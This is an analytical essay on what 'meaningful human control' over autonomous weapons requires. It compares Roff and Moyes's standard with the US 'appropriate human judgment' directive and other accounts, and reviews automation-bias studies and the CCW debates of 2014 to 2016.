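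There is little public evidence of how often learned target recognition fails in combat. Roff and Moyes noted in 2016 that much of what is known about autonomous weapons is either classified or speculative. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a trend towards larger areas, longer operation and potentially more complex or changeable target profiles, and reports concerns that such weapons may not be predictable enough. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), compiled by researchers at Royal Holloway and the University of Southern Denmark, covers 24 weapons. It draws on open sources that include manufacturers' brochures and factsheets, but a manufacturer's claims in a brochure don't establish how often its weapon is wrong. Military testers may know more, but outsiders cannot check whether a particular weapon meets the first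 element.

### Roff's database and Article 36's questions

Roff built her database because diplomats kept discussing the same two or three weapons, and the ICRC had asked for better data in 2015. She told the Future of Life Institute that she used public information on about 250 deployed systems made and used by the five largest arms exporters: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She also included some weapons still in development. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) gives the total as 284.

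Roff coded each weapon on about 20 variables. For each capability, such as satellite navigation or automatic target recognition, she recorded whether the weapon had it. She then combined and weighted the answers in three indices:

- Self-mobility measures how well a system can move around by itself.
- Self-direction measures how well it can find a location or target once it has an order.
- Self-determination measures whether it can plan, or set and change its own goals.

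Most "smart" weapons score high on the first two, according to Conn, but few if any have the third kind of capability. Many of the weapons are decades old, and militaries have upgraded them part by part. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, which reports on Roff's study, notes that homing was the first of the targeting technologies. Autonomy has therefore grown gradually in ordinary weapons, and someone looking for the first "killer robot" could easily miss it.

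The indices, however, measure features of the machine rather than human control. A loitering weapon gets the same self-direction score whether its crew sends it over an empty beach for ten minutes or over several towns for a day. Target recognition is a yes-or-no entry, which doesn't show how well a weapon recognizes targets. Roff's choice of countries would also exclude the Israeli Harpy, the most familiar example in the debate.

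The 2017 discussion paper by Article 36 takes a different approach. It lists questions that weapons reviewers should ask about a system and the procedures for using it. For example:

- Which objects other than the intended targets, including people, match the target profile?
- Can a commander restrict the area and the time enough to judge the force that the system may apply?
- What does the system report back, and can she switch it off or change its settings after activation?
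- Do the operating procedures allow for command responsibility, and who is accountable for the system's technical performance?

Reviewers have to consider the answers together and assess more than the individual machine. If an army connects a remotely piloted drone to a separate computer that sends it the command to fire, Article 36 wants a new review of the combined system, even though the drone has not changed.

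These questions address human control much more directly than Roff's scores do, but they don't define how much control is enough. Two honest reviewers could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether a commander's understanding is "sufficient". Article 36 accepts this and proposes the questions as guidance for a new legal obligation. Without that obligation, reviewers would have no specific basis for asking them. Roff's indices could still help decide which of several hundred weapons need such a review most urgently.

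### Accurate information

Intelligence officers, planners and trainers supply most of the information for the second element. The commander can rarely check all of it herself, so she has to decide how much to trust her sources. Roff and Moyes note that her confidence may depend on how close a source is to the events, how reliable it has been, and whether anyone can verify its information. Her confidence may also depend on other technical systems, and trusting those too much can bias her judgment.

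The destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 may show how this element can fail by itself. Popular Science discusses the possibility that the person who fired the Buk missile misread the launcher's radar and mistook the airliner for a military transport. The Buk's homing system is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling large transports from airliners. If this is what happened, a human chose the target and launched the missile in time, and the missile worked as expected, but the attack was still a disaster because the person had misidentified the target.

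The standard doesn't specify how many independent sources a commander needs or how old a photograph of the target area may be. Fixed numbers would be a mistake, since a photograph from yesterday may be good enough for attacking a bunker but useless for attacking a lorry, which can move. But without any minimum, a commander under pressure can always convince herself that she knows enough to attack.

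### Timely action and intervention

The third element requires a human to start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant, and timely intervention must remain possible afterwards. Roff and Moyes allow a human, a process or another system to intervene, and they say "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.

In his joint interview with Roff for the Future of Life Institute, Asaro asks for more than the joint paper does. He thinks control requires a human who could call off the system if necessary. He would presumably reject a weapon that has no radio link but disarms itself after ten minutes, while the joint paper's wording might allow it.

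If the joint paper counts such a timer as intervention, it seems to define intervention too broadly. A timer carries out a decision someone made before launch, and it cannot respond to news that a bus has entered the area. It is better to treat the timer as a limit on the attack's duration, which can make later intervention less necessary. For a ten-minute attack on a field the commander has just observed, such a limit may well be enough.

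Engineers have to provide the link and the stop button, and the armed forces have to provide an operator who has enough time and information to use them. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene. This element can also fail when the link works, if the operator approves whatever the machine recommends.

### Do people who approve recommendations use their judgment?

Air defence crews already work with automated recommendations. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system killed three people in friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews' processes and rules therefore contributed to the accidents, which suggests that having processes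 and rules is not enough for control.

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

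For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young people with a university background from the earlier study. Each participant saw ten aircraft, had seven or ten seconds to classify each as friendly or hostile, usually received advice, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

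These figures make the risk look smaller than it was, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and members of the public had an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training protects people from automation bias. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. Their experiment also did not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no warning, or how cadets perform when they have to check hundreds of targets at the end of a long shift.

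Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because they count every failure to switch as a rejection. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 trials for the cadets almost exactly match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

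Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) obtained more worrying results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, a robot advised participants who had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike.

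The two studies are compatible. In the easy rounds at West Point, participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Participants in Holbrook's experiments had to judge under uncertainty, and it is not foolish to defer to a robot that one believes sees better. An operator can therefore exercise judgment over a recommendation much more easily if she has an independent way to check it.

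People's own accounts of using such advice are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But someone who distrusts a computer's morals may still believe it when it identifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a study outside the military, participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and fully delegated the task in 12.2%. These figures measure how often people chose to check the AI, not how often they found its mistakes.

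Having a second person check the first one's work may help less than it seems. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Two analysts who learned the job with the same software are therefore not fully independent checks on each other.

Better technology can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to look closely at the next one, so progress on the first element may weaken the third.

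### AI targeting aids in war

The American Maven Smart System uses AI to help find and identify targets. It is not an autonomous weapon if humans approve the targets, but it shows how much pressure those humans may face. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

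The size of a staff matters because it limits how much time people can spend on each target. If twenty people each worked twelve hours a day and together processed a hypothetical 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes of one person's time per target. That may be plenty for a radar in the desert but far too little for an apartment block.

Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza is more controversial. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to check a target the system had suggested. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Even if they are right, somebody still has to judge each attack when commanders decide once how much doubt is acceptable for thousands of suggested targets. A longer check is useful only if the person making it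 is allowed and able to reject the suggestion.

### Accountability for the attack

The fourth element requires people to answer for the attacks they start and to know beforehand that they will have to. Governments must supply the investigators, records and courts. Roff and Moyes place primary accountability on the person whose action most directly links the information to the weapon, usually whoever orders the attack. They also want the organisations that produce such systems to be held accountable. Sanctions should be proportionate to the wrongdoing and the harm.

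Roff and Moyes argue that accountability is simpler if the weapon is a tool and not a moral or legal agent. The person who uses a tool is responsible for its use, so requiring a particular human to control each attack also establishes who is accountable for it. A commander is responsible for ordering a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she may also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under her effective control.

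The second part of this argument doesn't quite work, because command responsibility requires someone to have committed a crime, and a tool cannot commit one. If a weapon destroys a bus because of a software fault, and no soldier meant to harm civilians, there may be no crime that the general failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine can still apply to her if one of her officers uses the weapon to commit a crime, but it does not make her responsible for the weapon as if it were a soldier. Roff has also compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers could be guilty of dereliction of duty if they trained the animals badly. The comparison is useful for that duty, but an animal is an odd model for a tool because it has behaviour of its own.

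Critics who speak of an accountability gap fear that an autonomous weapon could cause a massacre for which nobody is adequately punished. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that a war crime generally requires intention, and that in practice people are not held responsible for events they did not anticipate. Victims also cannot sue a weapon's manufacturer as they could sue the maker of a self-driving car, so manufacturers have less reason to correct faults. In the same interview, Roff agreed that the law of war has no doctrine of negligence and that recklessness is not always enough to hold anyone responsible.

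The joint paper goes further and says that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. This is too strong. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. But it excluded mere negligence, and many accidents with autonomous weapons would probably involve negligence at most.

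Suppose an officer launches a weapon that searches for targets after her intelligence staff tell her that the area is empty. A technician has installed an outdated target profile, and the weapon kills a family in a camper van. The officer did what she reasonably could, the intelligence staff missed one vehicle, and the technician was careless. Investigators can find out who did what, as Roff and Moyes hope, and still have no war crime to charge anyone with. A military court could punish the technician for dereliction of duty, and the state could compensate the relatives, but critics would hardly consider such measures adequate after a much larger disaster.

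Much of this is also true of ordinary weapons. If a pilot bombs the wrong house because of an honest mistake in the intelligence, usually nobody goes to prison either. So the gap is partly a weakness of the law of war in general. Autonomous weapons could widen it, because more people contribute to the result and fewer of them can foresee it.

Schwarz has another objection to the idea of the weapon as a tool. She argues that complex technology shapes the choices of the people who use it. The US Army's ATLAS project, for example, was meant to let vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand, and it gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The operator is formally free to choose, but the software has already narrowed down what she considers, and she may not understand how. Schwarz is right about the psychology, but the operator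 still has some responsibility, just as a driver who follows a navigation system into a pedestrian zone is responsible for driving there. It would be unfair to blame only the operator, though, because the people who designed the list and set the pace influenced her choice. This supports the demand that they be held accountable too.

Commanders may also face more liability than the talk of a gap suggests. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* summarises the Canadian lawyer Leah West's argument that commanders who rely on autonomous weapons or AI decision aids could face criminal liability. West wants them to avoid using systems that might violate humanitarian law, even if this puts their own forces at greater risk. Her warning is plausible for a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and launches it anyway, but it would not cover the careless technician.

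A commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes only if she has effective control over them, so tying responsibility to control could reward people for having less of it. A binding duty to maintain control over each attack would remove this incentive, because launching a weapon without that control would itself be a breach. If states also made the breach a punishable offence, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the commander launched the weapon without the knowledge or the means to control the attack, not that she intended anyone's death.

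## Human control compared with "appropriate human judgment" and other accounts

The United States has not accepted a duty to maintain control over each attack. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In December 2016 Roff argued that this standard is equivalent to meaningful human control. Other writers have defined control differently from both, and several no longer require a human to control the individual attack.

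### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revised version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Much of the directive concerns design and testing. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that the first version required engineers to build in safeties and protect the weapon against tampering. It also required realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who authorise or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law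 of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need this approval if they do not target people.

The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get new input from the operator. This partly resembles Roff and Moyes's account, but the limit is whatever the commander intends. A weapon that searches a province for nine hours complies if the commander intended a nine-hour search of that province.

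American officials have deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. It adds that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The directive also does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told reporters when the new version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

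The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, but officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is true only if the decision to launch counts as being in the loop.

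### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, concerned that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI work, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) asked only for tighter definitions.

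The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the rewrite as an opportunity for the Pentagon, so the 2023 wording was still the public policy at the deadline.

The Pentagon had already revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans initiate them now, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But a department that considers human initiation appropriate today could decide next year that monitoring is enough, without changing the directive's central rule.

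### Nine hours over a coast

A commander exercises judgment when she decides that an attack is lawful and worth making. She has control if what happens still depends on her decision. Someone who fires whenever a light comes on, for example, controls whether the weapon fires but exercises no judgment. A commander who studies a district carefully, launches a weapon to search it for targets and then loses the radio link has exercised judgment, but her only remaining control comes from the limits she set beforehand.

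Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, can search for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander wants to send one over a coast with several towns. That morning's intelligence places three enemy radars on empty headlands. She understands the weapon, concludes that the attack is lawful, sets the search area and a search time of nine hours, and launches. In the sixth hour the enemy drives one of the radars into a hospital car park, and the weapon strikes it there.

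Her launch may have complied with the American directive. She made an informed decision about where, when and why to use the weapon, and the weapon stayed within the limits she set. A cautious American officer might have refused to launch because six-hour-old information is not good enough near towns, but the directive leaves that judgment to the people who apply it. Under Roff and Moyes's standard, the launch was unacceptable because nobody would be able to judge an attack on a radar that had moved. It would have been unacceptable even if all three radars had stayed on their headlands and nobody had been hurt.

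Both standards allow Israel's Iron Dome to shoot down rockets. American policy treats such supervised defences leniently, and Moyes's reasons for accepting a warship's close-in gun also apply to Iron Dome. Iron Dome may also stay on for nine hours, but a rocket in flight cannot become a civilian object during that time.

Meaningful human control and "appropriate human judgment" agree most easily where the surroundings hardly matter, but diverge when a sound judgment at launch can become outdated before the weapon strikes.

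### Roff's argument that the two are the same

In her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls that her December 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment? The Necessary Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that the two positions are "essentially saying the same thing".

She first argues that the United States already shares the legal basis of meaningful human control, because its Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons.

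Next, she argues that the law gives commanders both positive and negative obligations, and that these correspond to two kinds of control in American military doctrine. Positive control ensures that forces carry out authoritative orders, and negative control prevents unauthorised use. Nuclear weapons show why a military needs both, because a missile must launch if the president orders it and must not launch otherwise.

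Both kinds depend on who may authorise what. Officers hold different degrees of authority and may delegate particular tasks only within limits. In Roff's view, much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about these limits, even when people talk about technical feasibility or human dignity.

According to Article 36's summary of the paper, she held that commanders can keep making the judgments the law requires only if the deployment of autonomous weapons is seriously limited. She also rejected systems that can learn, because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects.

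### Does the reconciliation hold?

Roff is right that the two sides have more in common than their different terms suggest. Neither requires a person to press a button for every shot, and both want tested weapons, trained users and some limit on how long a weapon operates. But agreeing on who must judge leaves open when that person must make the judgment and how many strikes it may cover.

Positive and negative control do not settle this either. In the hospital radar case, nobody had judged the attack next to the hospital, yet the commander had positive control because the weapon did what she ordered. On an ordinary reading, she also had negative control, because no unauthorised person launched the weapon and it struck nothing outside its target profile or its area.

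Roff could reply that the commander had no authority to approve an attack she could not assess, so the strike was unauthorised even though it followed her order. The limits on delegation matter here. When a colonel delegates a strike to a captain, the captain acquires legal duties of his own and can refuse to attack. Because a weapon cannot acquire legal duties or refuse, the colonel may give it a task, such as finding a radar signal, but the duty to judge the attack remains hers.

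This is the best part of Roff's argument, because it derives a restriction from a premise the Pentagon has accepted. But it does not establish that the colonel must judge each attack shortly before it happens. Schmitt and Thurnher, who think a commander can make the necessary judgments by setting limits before launch, would say that the colonel has delegated only the task of applying those limits. Roff calls the question of delegation "the rub" but leaves its details out of the 2024 essay. Her reconciliation recasts the disagreement over "control" and "judgment" as one about delegation, which makes it clearer but does not help resolve it.

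Roff's rejection of learning systems also shows a difference in substance. The directive requires a weapon that changes through machine learning to be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service. If "appropriate judgment" meant what Roff takes it to mean, American policy would exclude such weapons instead of retesting them.

Retesting is sensible after an occasional software update, but it would not work for a weapon that kept learning in flight, because nobody could test it between its first strike and its second. Roff's reason applies most clearly to that weapon and less clearly to one whose developers froze its software after training, since commanders can at least learn from tests of the version they will use. If she meant to exclude every weapon that relies on machine learning, she would also need to argue that commanders can never learn enough from such tests.

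The two wordings are compatible but not equivalent. A government could interpret "appropriate" so strictly that a human had to judge every attack, and then Roff would be right in practice. But the directive does not require the United States to interpret it that way.

### Starting from today's weapons

Horowitz and Scharre tried to define meaningful human control by looking at how people use weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre consider him clearly in control. They conclude that a definition which excludes such attacks is useless, and they propose three components:

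- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to use it.

People exercise this control over the decision to use a weapon, mainly before launch. Horowitz and Scharre do not require a way to call the weapon back, and they deliberately leave open whether control must apply to each attack. When soldiers storm a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in front of him is a combatant. All of these decisions are meaningful, and Horowitz and Scharre do not choose among them.

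The omission matters for the Harpy over the coast. Their second component requires enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, so the verdict depends on whether the action is each strike or the launch. If it is each strike, the commander lacks that information, and they reach the same verdict as Roff and Moyes. If it is the launch, she may have enough, because the expected harm over the nine hours looks modest.

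A definition based on accepted practice is realistic, since no military would sign a treaty that outlawed most of its missiles. But accepted practice can change gradually, as Roff and Moyes fear the meaning of "attack" will, and the definition would change with it. Horowitz and Scharre themselves note that a faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets, which a faulty missile cannot do. This seems a good reason to treat a launch that leads to twenty strikes differently from a launch that leads to one.

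### Control spread over many people

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof objects that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and that an abstract concept is of little use if it ignores how militaries work. She thinks meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role, and looks instead at the whole targeting process.

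In a planned air strike on a bunker, for example, intelligence staff identify the target, lawyers review it and a commander approves it. The pilot does not choose the target and may see it only through a sensor. Someone who examined only the pilot's last few seconds before the strike would find very little control, although a dozen people may have considered the target for a week.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises three articles in the journal *International Law Studies*, extends the process back to the software developers. Their choice of training data influences which objects the weapon will mistake for targets, and their screen design influences what an operator notices. Commanders then set the area, the time and the permitted targets. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but they get tired and may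 be too slow, so in some ways they have the least control. On this account, the limits a commander sets can give people more control over the weapon than an operator's last-minute intervention.

This advice is useful for preventing accidents. If a weapon confuses ambulances with lorries because the training data contained too few ambulances, a vigilant operator is a poor remedy. Roff and Moyes could accept nearly all of the advice, since their three layers also include design and training. They differ from Ekelhof and the *International Law Studies* articles in requiring all these contributions to come together in each individual attack.

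This makes little difference for the bunker, because everyone in the process was working on the same target. The Harpy's developers, planners and crew could each exercise judgment conscientiously in their own jobs, but none of them would have considered the attack on the radar at the hospital.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of the Dutch government, which placed meaningful human control in a "wider loop" that includes planning. In their ESIL essay, they accept the wider loop for deliberate targeting of objectives that planners know in advance. They reject it for targets that a weapon finds along the way, because the state would still owe civilians a duty of care while its agents could no longer influence events.

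When control is spread among several people, responsibility is too. Just Security's summary contains a partial remedy, which is for states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when. If a state did this and named one person who had to judge each attack, it would come close to meeting Roff and Moyes's standard.

### Control as a response to reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over any autonomous system, including a self-driving car. They count the people and institutions around the machine as part of the system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can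 do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

The Harpy fails the first condition at the hospital because it responds only to the radar signal, even though its commander has an excellent reason not to strike there. Adding a supervisor would not help if he could not see the hospital on his screen. The account therefore explains why a person in the loop may have no real control, and the explanation does not depend on how many controls the person has or how long they have to act.

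But suppose engineers build a weapon that recognises hospitals and holds its fire whenever its commander would want it to. It satisfies the tracking condition over the whole coast for all nine hours, and it satisfies the tracing condition because the commander understands it and accepts responsibility. Yet nobody has judged any individual attack. Someone who mainly wants to protect civilians will see this as an advantage of the account, because it rewards better machines. Roff and Moyes would have to reject it, since their legal argument requires a human to judge each attack however well the weapon performs.

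The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, defines "tracking" differently. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. The commander on the coast may have this control over the outcome "an enemy radar is destroyed", but not over "an enemy radar is destroyed and no patient is hurt", because that depends on where the enemy parks.

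Amoroso and Tamburrini add that she has to know whether the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She should be less confident of this as the place becomes more cluttered and the enemy does more to surprise her. Himmelreich's definition does not mention individual attacks, but used in this way it gives a reason to keep them small, since a commander can more easily be confident about one field for ten minutes than about a coast for nine hours.

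### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for a single level of control for all weapons. Letting commanders exercise control only at the planning stage is too permissive, and forbidding every kind of autonomy would outlaw Iron Dome, to which few people object. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

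1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that a human defined at activation, with no further involvement.

The first two levels are the default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on the mission, the place and the technology. In their ESIL essay, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 3 when humans have already chosen the target during planning and someone only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. They also suggest level 3 as a minimum for weapons that target people where there are no civilians, such as South Korea's robot sentry on the border with the North, so that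 a human can check whether a soldier is surrendering. Level 4 could be enough for purely defensive systems like Iron Dome. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm should count in favour of returning to level 1 or 2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default still applies to each individual attack, but it is stricter than Roff and Moyes's standard. It prohibits warheads that search one field for thirty seconds and strike the tanks in it, because they operate at level 5, whereas Moyes accepts such an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini should probably add an exception for brief searches of small, observed areas.

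Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasons for wanting control are also broader. They want a human to catch the machine's errors, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to make the moral decision to kill. The last role protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, but it is the most controversial. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this comparison reduces killing to a check of whether the target is legitimate. Their reply will persuade people who already think a soldier is owed a human decision, but Burri could say that they still have to prove that.

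Engineers can see much more clearly what to build from a numbered scale than from "meaningful" or "appropriate", but the scale is less informative about how the operator thinks. At level 3, a tired operator who approves every suggestion and one who studies each target for ten minutes both satisfy the procedure. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require training against automation bias and machines whose data and reasons humans can understand, though they admit that current technology makes this difficult for learning systems.

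Because the exceptions depend on international agreement, a military power that relies on a level 5 weapon would have to persuade other states to allow it before using it. This requirement is a strong safeguard against the gradual weakening of standards, but it also gives that power an obvious reason not to join the treaty.

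## How the standard was argued at the expert meetings of 2014 to 2016

The parties to the CCW first met to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Delegations from 87 countries came. According to the UN disarmament office's page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the mandate was only to discuss questions, and the chair reported "under his own responsibility". The second meeting, in April 2015, had the same limits. The third, in April 2016, could agree on recommendations, but only by consensus.

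### What Article 36 asked delegates to do

In its memorandum for the first meeting, Article 36 asked governments to do four things:

- reaffirm that humans must exercise meaningful control over the use of weapons
- explain how they controlled the weapons they already had, especially "automatic" and "semi-autonomous" ones
- explain how their national policies defined human control
- support an explicit prohibition of weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks

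A government that opposed any new law could still agree to the first three requests. Only the fourth called for a prohibition or mentioned individual attacks, so a delegate could endorse the other three without taking a position on whether human control had to apply to each attack.

Article 36 illustrated the second request with the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Its radar seeker compares what it detects with a stored target signature, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no match. The crew can program it to start searching only at a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a marked area. But in Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each attack until impact. Britain had therefore already decided how much control this missile needed in that war, and other governments could have described similar decisions about their own weapons.

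Article 36 suggested in its opening statement that the talks focus on control over individual attacks, according to its *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. Two days later its director, Thomas Nash (2014), told delegates in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that commanders must judge the legality of attacks case by case.

Roff also spoke at this meeting on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. She questioned the assumption that militaries could keep one domain, such as the air or the sea, separate from the others, and said that no space is unoccupied. Her committee argued that effective control over autonomous systems was impossible because their behaviour is probabilistic and therefore unpredictable. This was stricter than her position with Moyes two years later, which required only sufficient predictability.

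In April 2015, according to Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons*, the organisation presented the phrase "meaningful human control" to delegates as a way to structure the debate and handed out a new paper on its key issues. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* summarises four papers that the organisation circulated a year later, including its joint paper with Roff and a critique of British policy. By then Article 36 mainly wanted governments to work out the elements of control, even if they preferred an adjective other than "meaningful".

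### Which states took up the phrase

Wareham (2014) writes in *Report on Activities* that at the first meeting, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom stressed "meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions".

This wording is Mary Wareham's summary, and it leaves out "individual attacks". The omission matters because a general can decide to target every fuel tanker in a province without judging any individual attack. Wareham also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so she had an interest in finding agreement.

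Support is weaker in the written record. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted nine states that mentioned human control in statements posted on the UN's website in 2014. Austria, Germany, Norway and Switzerland are among the nine, but Croatia is not. Of the five, only Austria and Germany appear on the list of states that called such control necessary that year. Germany's statement concerned "the decision to kill another human being". Switzerland asked for further discussion of the concept. According to Wareham, Croatia spoke in favour of it in the closing session, but a count of posted texts would not include this. The five countries therefore supported human control to different degrees, and there is little evidence that all of them accepted control over each attack.

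The chair's report was also cautious. He wrote that many speakers thought the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy" (quoted in Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, 2014). Others wanted to study it further.

More countries took up the phrase at the April 2015 meeting, which 90 countries attended. Wareham (2015) writes in *Report on Activities* that 18 of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in meaningful human control. About two-thirds of the speakers said humans needed meaningful, effective or adequate control. Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia said an international ban on weapons without it should not be "unthinkable". The Czech Republic agreed that the decision to end someone's life required such control but thought it would be hard to establish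 what that control entailed.

The number of states that mentioned human control in the posted statements rose from nine in 2014 to at least 27 in 2015. Not all of the 27 supported the concept. France called the phrase "too vague", and Israel thought the requirement unnecessary.

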